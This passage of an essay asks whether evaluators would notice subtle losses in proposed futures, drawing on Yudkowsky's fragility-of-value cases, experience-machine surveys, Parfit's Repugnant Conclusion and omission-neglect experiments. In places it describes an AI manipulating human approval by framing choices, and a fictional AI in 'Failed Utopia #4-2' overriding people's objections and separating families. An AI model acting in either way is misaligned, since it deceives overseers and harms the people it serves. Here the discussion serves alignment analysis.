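Overlooking a missing component loses much less value when the component adds to the total than when it multiplies it. Suppose 5% of proposals lack some ingredient and the evaluator approves 92% of those. If the ingredient multiplies and has fallen to 1%, the average loss is about 4.6% of the ideal value per proposal. If it adds with a weight of 10%, the average loss is about 0.46%. Small losses can still add up, and an evaluator who overlooked seven such components in the same future would lose 69% of its value.

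### What the description leaves out

The three cases in *Value is Fragile* are awkward evidence for the omission premise. They describe nearly total losses of a kind that is supposed to be hard to see, yet readers see at once what is wrong with them. Yudkowsky needs only a sentence or two to describe a mind that replays a single experience forever, and few readers would need a theory of boredom before objecting.

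But he names the missing ingredient in each case. An AI or a salesman could describe the same futures truthfully without doing so.

| Future | A description that reveals the loss | A true description that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| No boredom | A mind replays one experience forever | Every moment is better than anything a human has felt, and nobody ever tires of it |
| Empty feelings | A mind feels loved and successful, but has no friends and has achieved nothing | Love, pride and the thrill of discovery fill every day |
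| No consciousness | A machine makes discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them | Science advances faster than ever, and there is no war, disease or pain |

Someone who would reject all three futures after reading the middle column might well approve them after reading the right-hand one. The futures are equally bad in both columns, so whether people notice the loss seems to depend more on how it is described than on its size. These examples are invented, and experiments on how well people notice absences are a better test of this idea.

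An evaluator could also ask about the ingredients listed in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky says that a worthwhile civilization would have sentient beings with enjoyable experiences that don't just repeat and are about something besides pleasant feelings. Its members would learn, discover and choose freely. An evaluator who asked about each item and received true answers would reject all three futures. An ingredient is therefore fairly easy to check for once someone has named it. The omission premise is more worrying for ingredients that nobody has thought of.

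The same essay gives a reason for pessimism. Yudkowsky thinks that when people try to be open-minded about the future, they picture strange alien worlds that they could learn to appreciate. They don't imagine "an alternative so awful that it would wake you up", such as his example of an unconscious machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips.

This is a failure of imagination, and the same people would presumably object to the paperclips if someone described them. But every description leaves things out, and evaluators have to imagine them. Someone who reads about a thriving galactic civilization will probably picture conscious people with friends, even if it has none, because every civilization they know of had them. So people can be good at recognizing a missing ingredient when someone points it out and still be bad at noticing it themselves.

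Forethought describes a future it calls common-sense utopia, in which most people would find little wrong. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose from many cultures, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital beings suffer very little. Forethought argues that even this future could have a flaw that makes it lose much of its value. For example, few readers would think to ask whether people own the digital beings, which the description leaves open. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their lives and want to do their work.

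### Would capable agents explore anyway?

One objection to the case of the mind without boredom is that no capable mind would get stuck like that, because an agent that never tries anything new never finds better ways of getting what it wants. On this view, any intelligent agent would acquire boredom as a useful habit, so a future without novelty is unlikely to arise.

Yudkowsky answers that exploring is useful only up to a point. The standard example of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is a row of levers that give different rewards. An agent with limited time should try several levers, work out which one gives the best rewards, and then pull it until time runs out. If the levers' rewards never change, the share of time worth spending on exploration shrinks as the total time grows. In the usual mathematical version, the number of pulls on inferior levers grows only about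 as fast as the logarithm of the total number of pulls. Going from a million pulls to a billion multiplies the total by 1,000, but multiplies the pulls on inferior levers by only about 1.5.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat exactly that kind until the end of time. It would know that humans found this boring, but it wouldn't care. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to want only cheesecake.)

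The superintelligence would also have no reason to give itself a sense of boredom, since this would take resources away from making cheesecake. The supplement compares the idea to a drug that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. Hardly anyone would want the drug, even though opening car doors is useful.

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: something fun that we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of behaviors useful for finding things out. He argues that an effective AI needs the behaviors but wouldn't necessarily enjoy them or value them for their own sake.

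One commenter on his post draws on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, to argue that robots that pool their experience could manage without curiosity. Each robot could commit fanatically to one theory of the world until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from the results. Another commenter, by contrast, expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives are very effective at improving an AI's abilities during training.

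The answer from the levers depends on the payoffs staying the same. If they change, the best lever may not stay the best, so a good strategy never stops exploring completely. Continued competition would keep agents exploring, because each would have to respond to what the others had learned. Yudkowsky's case is more plausible for a single agent with no rivals. If the objection succeeds, it makes a future without novelty less likely, but it doesn't show that people would notice one. It extends to the other two cases only if capable agents also need to be conscious or to have real relationships.

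### Do repeated pleasures keep their worth?

A different objection is that repetition may not be so bad. Many people enjoy playing the same simple video game thousands of times, and a hedonist could count every replay of a wonderful moment at full value.

Philosophers have argued about repetition in connection with immortality. The best-known argument is Bernard Williams's, which Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin (2021) sets out in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*. It concerns Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has lived for about 300 years at the biological age of 42. Williams says she is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

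Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. Some desires, such as wanting a good meal, matter only if you are going to be alive anyway. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or fight for justice, give you a reason to go on living, and Williams called these categorical desires. Over an endless life, he argued, either your categorical desires change so much that the future person is no longer you, or you keep them and they stop motivating you.

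John Martin Fischer replied that some desires could keep a person going indefinitely, because their objects can never be fully obtained or can be repeated without end. A person can enjoy music, good food or prayer again and again, especially with some time in between. Mitchell-Yellin reports that other critics think an immortal's boredom would depend on that person's psychology. Mitchell-Yellin would rather ask what people value than what they desire. The greatest threat to an endless life is then "the disappearance of what one takes to be worthwhile", rather than getting too much of what one wants. On this view, a life can lose its meaning because the world no longer contains something the person values.

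Fischer's reply doesn't show that a mind replaying one experience has a worthwhile existence. His immortal remembers earlier pleasures, waits between them and has other things to do, while Yudkowsky's mind has only a single moment. But the reply does count against simply multiplying by novelty. A life of favorite meals and familiar music, with an occasional discovery, might have only 1% of the proper level of novelty, but it is surely worth more than 1% of a life with the proper level. Raising novelty to the power 0.1 fits both judgments better, since it makes a future with no novelty worthless but leaves most of the value in one that has a little.

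The case is less clear if the mind forgets each replay before the next begins, because every run is then as fresh as the first. Whether the later runs add anything depends on whether variety matters in itself or only because people get tired of repetition. Forethought raises the same question about a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If diversity is morally important, that future could lose almost all of its value even though everyone in it has an excellent life.

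## Thought experiments about futures that lack one thing

Yudkowsky spends only a few sentences on each of his three minds. Other writers have given more detailed descriptions of futures that lack one thing, and researchers have asked hundreds of people what they think of one such future, the experience machine.

### Life in the experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe the experiences were real. Every two years they would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose their next experiences from a large library. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after others.

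Nozick expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is kind or brave. Finally, the machine limits them to a world no deeper than humans can construct. The machine takes away contact with reality while leaving every pleasant feeling in place.

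Nozick's 1989 version of the argument includes a case without a machine. A man is happy all his life, and would say that he takes pride in his art and has admiring friends, a devoted partner and loving children. But the critics and his friends snicker at his work behind his back, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Nozick thought that few people who heard the full story would call this a wonderful life. Because the man never finds out, an evaluator could not discover what is wrong by asking him and would need information that he lacks.

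Most people refuse the machine as Nozick first described it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those 66 seemed to reject part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Of the 1,642 philosophers in PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% would not enter the machine and 13% would.

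Felipe De Brigard asked the opposite question, whether people already in the machine would leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he had students imagine being told that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and being asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Half of the last group chose to stay in the machine.

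De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He restated the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). If he is right, people turn down Nozick's machine largely because they would have to leave the life they know, and people already in the machine would turn down reality for the same reason.

To reduce the bias, Weijers asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. A small majority thought he should spend the rest of his life in the machine. But Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can value reality and still think Boris should give it up for so much extra pleasure. Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

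| What people read | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 scenario | 79 | 16% |
| You are already in the machine, with no details of your real life | 24 | 46% |
| You are already in the machine, and are really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| You are already in the machine, and are really a millionaire in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris would have much more pleasure in the machine | About 80 | 55% |
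| Boris would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. People who didn't mind would also have picked each answer about equally often. A better objection is that people didn't have to give up any happiness to choose reality. Anyone who suspects that reality might matter even slightly should then choose it, so the result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

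De Brigard's students would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested the effect of relationships with a new scenario. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people read the same scenario, but were also told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. Of these, 68% thought they should accept. A good part of the apparent preference for reality may therefore be a preference for staying with particular people.

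When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill makes people feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world, so they give up less by taking it.

### What the surveys imply for recognition

Everyone in the machine surveys knew that the experiences were fake. Those who chose the machine were willing to give up contact with reality, so their answers don't show that evaluators overlook its loss. The answers are better evidence of how large the loss is. If a life without contact with reality were nearly worthless, no amount of pleasure should have tempted people, yet about half accepted the trade on Boris's behalf. This fits better with a formula that adds the value of reality to the other values in a life than with one that multiplies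 them by it.

The surveys are more troubling for anyone who wants a stable verdict. An AI seeking approval for a future spent in machines could admit that the experiences were fake and still win a majority. It could ask people to choose for strangers, ask them only after their friends had gone in, or move them into machines first and then ask whether they wanted to leave.

Framing explains only part of the variation. Life in prison differs from life in Monaco, and someone who values reality could still prefer the machine to prison. The samples also differed, which may partly explain why Weijers got 16% from students in one study and 42% from online workers in another. The short descriptions also leave out facts that should affect the answer. *Contact with reality*, a forum post, argues that being plugged into a machine doesn't settle how much contact with reality a person has. That also depends,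 for instance, on whether they know where they are and whether the other people they meet are real. Nozick thought a machine shared by everyone might be less objectionable, though still objectionable.

Choosing expert evaluators would probably not help much. Guido Löhr (2018) gave several versions of the scenario to philosophers and laypeople, and the Internet Encyclopedia reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. They were also about as likely as laypeople to ignore parts of the scenario or to add things to it.

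### Perfect partners in "Failed Utopia #4-2"

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a man named Stephen wakes up in an unfamiliar place with a beautiful woman and a wrinkled figure that looks like a villain. The figure, an AI, tells him that his wife, Helen, and his daughter, Lisa, are healthy and will have long and happy lives, but that he will not see them for a long time, by which time things between them will have changed.

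The AI's maker had wanted it to make people happy and given it 107 precautions against doing so in the wrong way. The AI concluded that men and women can make each other fairly happy, but not as happy as possible. It therefore separated men from women and created an ideal new partner for each person, including the woman for Stephen.

A truthful salesman could make this future sound wonderful by saying that everyone is healthy, safe, and living with a person who suits them better than anyone they have ever met. It sounds much worse to say that an AI broke up families across the world without asking anyone.

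It is harder to say exactly what this future lacks than what the experience machine lacks. The new partners are conscious people, and Stephen's love for his new partner could be as real as his love for Helen. The AI destroyed particular relationships that people had chosen and built over years, and it took away their freedom to decide whether to keep them. Someone who thinks love is valuable only for how it feels, or that one loving relationship can replace another, may not see much of a loss.

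Stephen sees it as soon as the AI explains what has happened, because he remembers Helen and the promises he made to her, but he can't do anything about it. The AI already understands his objections and knows that people would not have wanted this if they had foreseen the results, but it doesn't care. The AI's 107 precautions don't include a rule against making people happy over their objections, because its maker realized that people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

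People in the story recognize the bad outcome, but only after the AI has acted. The maker could have prevented the outcome, but thought of 107 things that might go wrong and missed this one. If the AI had first shown people the plan, many would presumably have rejected it, as long as it mentioned their families. Asking Stephen years later would be a less reliable check, since by then he might be happy with his new partner.

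Readers disagreed about how bad the outcome was, and some said in online discussions that it sounded like a great utopia. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably press a button to swap the present world for the one in the story, because people are dying now and the new world would give humanity more time to do better. The story's world could be better than today's and still be a failed utopia compared with what a better-designed AI could have achieved.

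One critic noticed a different omission. Neither Stephen nor the AI mentions friends, coworkers or teammates of the other sex, though the critic wrote that a five-year-old boy would immediately ask about his friends who are girls. Another reader replied that the story was only meant to show one of countless ways in which an AI could get things almost right. Even so, the complaint is a good example of an evaluator noticing what a description leaves out, because Yudkowsky directed readers' attention to the lost marriages and a reader could easily have discussed only those.

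### A society with nobody there to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an uninhabited society that has magnificent technology but no conscious beings, and compares it to "a Disneyland without children". His paper "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes one way people could end up with such a society.

Suppose that people copy their minds into computers and have to compete for work. A copied mind could save effort by paying a specialized program to do its arithmetic, and then another to put its thoughts into words. Later it could hire a program to manage its life according to its goals. Each purchase makes the mind more competitive, until the economy consists of programs that trade services with one another. Bostrom worries that these programs and the system as a whole might all lack consciousness.

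A description of this society could include scientific discoveries, enormous wealth, and agents that plan and negotiate. The agents might even write about love and grief if their designs retained enough of the original human minds. These details would make the description fuller, but they would also make the society seem more inhabited. None of the agents is conscious, and an evaluator may have no way to discover this crucial fact.

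The happy artist's friends know what they really think of him, and a detective could discover his partner's affairs. But in Bostrom's society there may be no insider who knows the truth and no outward sign of it. An unconscious program can't notice that it lacks experiences, and if it says it has them, it isn't exactly lying.

Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence. PhilPeople's survey asked which groups include at least some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some would be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. The survey also asked about zombies, beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. About 24% thought zombies were possible, 37% thought them conceivable but not possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable.

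If zombies are possible, a complete physical description of a society does not logically guarantee that anyone in it is conscious. An evaluator would also need to know which physical systems give rise to experience in the actual world. Functionalists, who were 33% of those asked about theories of consciousness, think consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. A functionalist could tell whether the programs are conscious from a detailed enough account of how they work, but only after finding out which functions matter. Identity theorists, at 13%, hold that mental states are brain states, so they may doubt that a computer could have experiences like ours, however well it imitates a brain.

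Three evaluators could therefore read the same complete file and reach different conclusions, even if they all agreed that a society without consciousness would be worthless. They would disagree about whether anyone in the society was conscious, whereas everybody who disagreed about Boris had the relevant facts.

An evaluator could avoid this miss by rejecting any future in which it is unclear whether the inhabitants are conscious. But the same rule would reject a civilization of billions of digital people, and if they were in fact conscious and happy, that would be a huge false alarm. Keeping some biological humans in every future would be a less drastic precaution, since 95% of the philosophers accepted that adult humans are conscious. But if everyone else turned out to be unconscious, most of the possible value would still be missing.

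### From Mozart to muzak and potatoes

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a loss that happens in small steps, unlike the earlier cases, in which something goes missing all at once or an evaluator judges only the finished result. In "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986), he imagined a series of worlds that begins with world A, where people have extremely good lives. World B has more people, whose lives are slightly less good, and the series continues in this way to world Z, where a gigantic population has lives barely worth living. Nothing in Z is bad, but the only good things left are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded background music played in shops.

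Suppose each step doubles the population and makes each life 20% less good. Total well-being then grows by 60% each step. After the 25 steps from A to Z, each life has about 0.4% of its original value, but total well-being is about 127,000 times as large.

Parfit noticed that although Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, there is a fairly smooth range of music between them. Haydn is not as good as Mozart but still very good, some other music is nearly as good as Haydn's, and so on down. He thought the same was true of most other good things, including relationships. An evaluator who compares B with A will read that twice as many people have excellent lives, and that they listen to Haydn instead of Mozart. That sounds like progress, and so does the next comparison, partly because nobody in B would mention Mozart.

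Someone who compares Z directly with A is much more likely to object. Z has no Mozart, no Haydn and none of the other things people now count among the best in life. Yet someone describing Z alone could truthfully say that nobody suffers, that every life is worth living, and that total well-being is far higher than in any earlier world.

This seems to show that judging one step at a time hides an enormous loss. But if B is better than A, C is better than B, and so on, then Z ought to be better than A. An evaluator who denies this has to find a mistake in at least one of the steps or explain how each step can be an improvement without Z being better than A.

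In 1986, Parfit considered the view that losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse, even if people gain a great deal overall. On this view, the outcome becomes worse as soon as Mozart's music is lost, so anyone who approved B had already missed a loss of value. But it is hard to believe that the best music is worth more than any amount of music that is almost as good.

Parfit suggested a different answer in "Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?" (2016). The Repugnant Conclusion is his term for the claim that a world like Z would be better than one like A. He argued that very different goods can be compared only imprecisely. For example, two novelists may not be exactly equal even though neither is better than the other. A third novelist might be slightly worse than the first and still be no worse than the second. So "no worse than" doesn't always carry over from one comparison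 to the next, and Z could be worse than A even if each world in Parfit's series is no worse than the one before.

An evaluator who approves any change that leaves the world no worse could approve every step from A to Z without making a single incorrect judgment. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to keep a record of A and compare every proposal with it, as well as with the current world.

Some utilitarians accept that Z is better. They can say that people object to it because nobody can imagine so many lives. If so, the small comparisons are right and the comparison of A with Z is misleading. Parfit tried to avoid the large numbers by asking about a single life. He imagined choosing between a century of ecstasy and a drab eternity of muzak and potatoes, and thought the century would be better for him. But an eternity is no easier to imagine than a huge population, so this may not persuade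 anyone who already accepts Z.

### When more information helps

The happy artist's life looks very different after one added sentence about the secret affairs, and so does "Failed Utopia #4-2" after one about the broken families. Evaluators who might miss such losses need fuller and more honest descriptions. Bostrom's society would also look different if someone added that it contained no conscious beings, but it may be impossible to know whether this is true. More observations will not help until someone has a better theory of consciousness.

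A fuller description of Z would help much less, because the evaluator could know everything about Z and the world just before it and still approve the last step. The evaluator would see the loss only by comparing Z with A.

No amount of information or comparison would resolve all of the disagreement. Two people can agree about every detail of Boris's options and still disagree about which life he should choose. Arrieta Zefferino studied this kind of disagreement in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* by having participants make choices for other people who held false beliefs. Of the participants, 42% treated the other person's welfare as independent of that person's beliefs, 22% treated only beliefs as important, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality.

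Some of the 22% might approve of the happy artist's life even after reading every detail of the deception. They would disagree with Nozick about what makes a life go well, but they would not have overlooked anything.

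## How well people notice what is absent

The omission premise concerns people who would object to a loss but don't notice it. The experiments that bear on it use simpler material than possible futures. Psychologists have removed branches from diagrams, arguments from articles and features from product descriptions, then measured whether readers allowed for what was missing.

### The car that won't start

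In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full version had six branches for specific kinds of problem: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered all other problems. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people had to imagine 100 occasions when a car wouldn't start and estimate how many belonged to each branch.

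Some people saw a diagram with three of the main branches missing. If they had fully allowed for the gap, they would have raised the share for "all other problems" by the amount that people who saw the full diagram gave to those three branches.

| Who judged | Missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
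| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

Ninety-three students saw the full diagram, while 29 and 26 saw the two shortened ones. The group of 29 moved only about a sixth of the missing branches' probability to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The group of 26 moved a little over a quarter. A second study gave similar results, and people with a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

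The students presumably knew that cars have ignition systems. The instructions began with a driver putting a key in the ignition switch, and included a warning that the branches probably didn't cover everything. So people can overlook something familiar that they would readily agree is important. This supports the omission premise better than a failure to think of something exotic would.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. The mechanics may have done a little better than that, since they moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened diagram. But only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one, so the difference could be due to chance. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence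 in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

### Why "other" stays small

Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

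Doctors with the long list gave a total probability of 69% to everything except the first two diagnoses. Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above", and thought gastroenteritis about twice as likely as the other group did. The most obvious diagnosis missing from the short list was appendicitis, which almost all of them had presumably heard of, since it is the textbook cause of pain in that spot.

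Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that a longer list can remind people of possibilities they forgot, and that naming a possibility also draws attention to it even if they hadn't forgotten it. They then asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, die later that year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164% instead of 100%. Nobody could have forgotten that a patient who survives one period might die in the next, so poor memory can't explain this.

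A rival explanation has little to do with noticing. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by giving every category on the list an equal share and then adjust too little. Each category starts at about 14% if the list has seven, and at 25% if it has four. On this account, "other" stays small partly because it is just one category on the list. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

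If Fox and Clemen are right, the car experiment is weaker evidence about evaluators, who approve or reject a plan rather than divide 100 points among categories. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested the equal-shares idea by repeating experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. They varied the wording of some questions to suggest different numbers of possibilities. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Most of the probability questions gave the expected result, though the effects were generally smaller than in 2003. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for the effect in the one experiment where people made a choice instead of estimating a probability.

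Leaving possibilities unmentioned may affect people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Of the students whose case notes mentioned five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a head scan, compared with 20% of those whose notes mentioned only sinusitis. Both versions included a statement that many diagnoses were possible. The difference is about nine students, so I would not rely on it heavily.

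### Missing features and missing sentences

An ingredient can be missing from a future or just from its description. In the car experiment, only the description was incomplete, since the cars still had ignition systems. Other experiments test how well people notice when the thing itself lacks a feature.

Animals and people learn more easily from a feature's presence than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury demonstrated it around 1970 with pigeons that pecked at a lighted key for food. The pigeons learned much better when a black dot on the key meant food was available than when the dot meant it wasn't.

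Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst (1980) found that adults notice the presence of a feature more easily than its absence. In one of their experiments, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert retells it in *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006), people saw sets of three-letter combinations, learned which combination in each set was special, and had to work out why. They needed about 34 sets to find the rule when the special combination was the only one with a T, but nobody found it when the special combination was the only one without a T.

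Vision works in a similar way. People can find a circle with a line through it almost instantly among plain circles, however many there are, but finding a plain circle among circles with lines takes longer with every circle added.

But an absence can be obvious when it violates a strong expectation. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a smile will notice a missing front tooth. The people in Newman's experiment had no reason to expect a T, whereas evaluators do expect people to have friends.

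A written description of the same smile might not mention teeth, and then even a perceptive reader couldn't tell whether any were missing. Similarly, if a description of a future doesn't mention friendship, an evaluator can't tell whether that future lacks it. The evaluator can only notice the omission and ask about it.

### Satisfied with half the arguments

People often don't feel any need to ask what information is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for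 staying separate.

In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. Yet people with half the arguments rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide just as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendations, at 71 points out of 100 compared with 65.

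As Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, these readers could not have known which arguments were missing. They could have noticed that all the arguments supported the same side, but nothing in their ratings suggests that this bothered them. But people across the groups said they still had some questions, and they rated their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100 on average. They might well have read more if someone had offered it.

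Marketing researchers use the term "omission neglect" for people's insensitivity to missing information. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and Paul Herr (1992) found that people who knew little about a type of product judged a product about as strongly from a few features as from many. People who knew more were cautious when information about important features was missing.

People also stop looking sooner than they expect to. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) found that people overestimated how much evidence they and others would examine before reaching a judgment. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments, and this was one of the 14 that replicated. An evaluator who sincerely promises to read a whole plan before approving it may therefore decide after the first few pages.

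The order of the pages then matters a lot. *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025) makes a similar point about the internet, where platforms rank information and readers have attention only for the top of the list.

### A torn cover and 10,000 missing entries

Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

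Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary with 20,000 entries gives them a standard, and they notice that the first lacks 10,000 entries it could have had.

Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to the contrast between gross and subtle losses. The visible damage was minor and the missing entries were important, but people who saw only one dictionary responded mainly to the damage. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues (2023) mostly replicated a later set of Hsee's experiments on the same kind of reversal.

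Comparing two futures, though, helps someone notice what one lacks only if the other has it. Ten proposals from the same designer might all lack the same thing. The present world contains friendship, novelty and consciousness, so it is a useful comparison, at least until people's idea of what is normal changes.

Comparisons can also cause false alarms. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) found that people who compare options side by side tend to overestimate how much the differences will affect their happiness. Someone comparing two excellent futures might reject one over a difference its inhabitants would never care about.

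### Bad things that are present

Roy Baumeister and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning, first impressions and other topics. They concluded that bad events and information generally have more effect than good ones, and found hardly any exceptions. For example, people tend to be more upset about losing money than pleased about gaining the same amount, and one bad deed can outweigh several good ones when people judge someone's character.

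Later work makes this negativity bias look smaller and less universal. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir (2019) measured the bodily responses of more than 1,000 people in 17 countries as they watched the news. Negative stories provoked stronger responses on average, but individuals varied widely. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy and found that each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, a modest effect. David Gal and Derek Rucker (2018) argued that the evidence doesn't support a general tendency for losses to have more impact than gains.

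Studies of angry faces had a similar history. An early experiment suggested that people immediately notice an angry face in a happy crowd, but other researchers traced the result to dark patches in the photographs. Many later studies did find that angry faces were easier to spot than happy ones, though some found no difference or the opposite.

For gross catastrophes, the recognition asymmetry doesn't depend on a strong negativity bias, since people would object to a nuclear war without one. The bias matters more when a description has more details than the evaluator can attend to, because the evaluator is then more likely to notice the unpleasant ones.

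Even deaths can escape notice if they are undramatic. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated how many people died each year from 41 causes. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the estimates for homicide were nearly four times those for diabetes. In general, people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. The two newspapers the researchers examined had the same bias. They ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

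These findings predict that evaluators will spot vivid harms well, undramatic harms less well, and absences poorly. Someone who would reject a plan that involved massacring 10,000 people might approve one that caused a million extra deaths from diabetes over several decades.

### What helps people notice

A general warning that something is missing doesn't seem to help much. The students in the car experiment had one, and they still assigned most of the missing probability to the wrong branches. A stronger warning might make people more suspicious, but every description of a future is incomplete, so the warning would apply equally to good and bad proposals. It would lower people's threshold for objecting without making them better at telling the two apart. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that people ask themselves whether they have enough information and list their remaining questions before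 judging, but didn't test this.

People notice what is absent better when they name specific possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors "unpack" broad categories, replacing "none of the above" with particular diseases. Kardes and colleagues (2006) found that people were more sensitive to a product's missing features if they considered their own criteria before reading about it. An evaluator could likewise write down what a good future needs before seeing any proposal. The list doesn't have to specify everything of value, because it is only meant to prompt questions.

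Telling people to think harder about what else could be missing may backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to come up with more reasons for a fault found the task harder, and then gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there was little else to find. Further experiments suggested that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people rely on the reasons they recalled.

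The school experiment gave the most encouraging result. About half of the people who had read one-sided articles went on to read the missing arguments. Roughly two-thirds of them kept their original recommendation, but enough changed it that the groups' final recommendations matched the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to keep their first opinions, and think people didn't because the school was fictional and nobody had strong views about it. People may be less flexible about the future of civilization. Still, the result suggests that assigning a second person to supply what the first description leaves out could correct many misses, if that person knows what is missing.

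### From cars to whole futures

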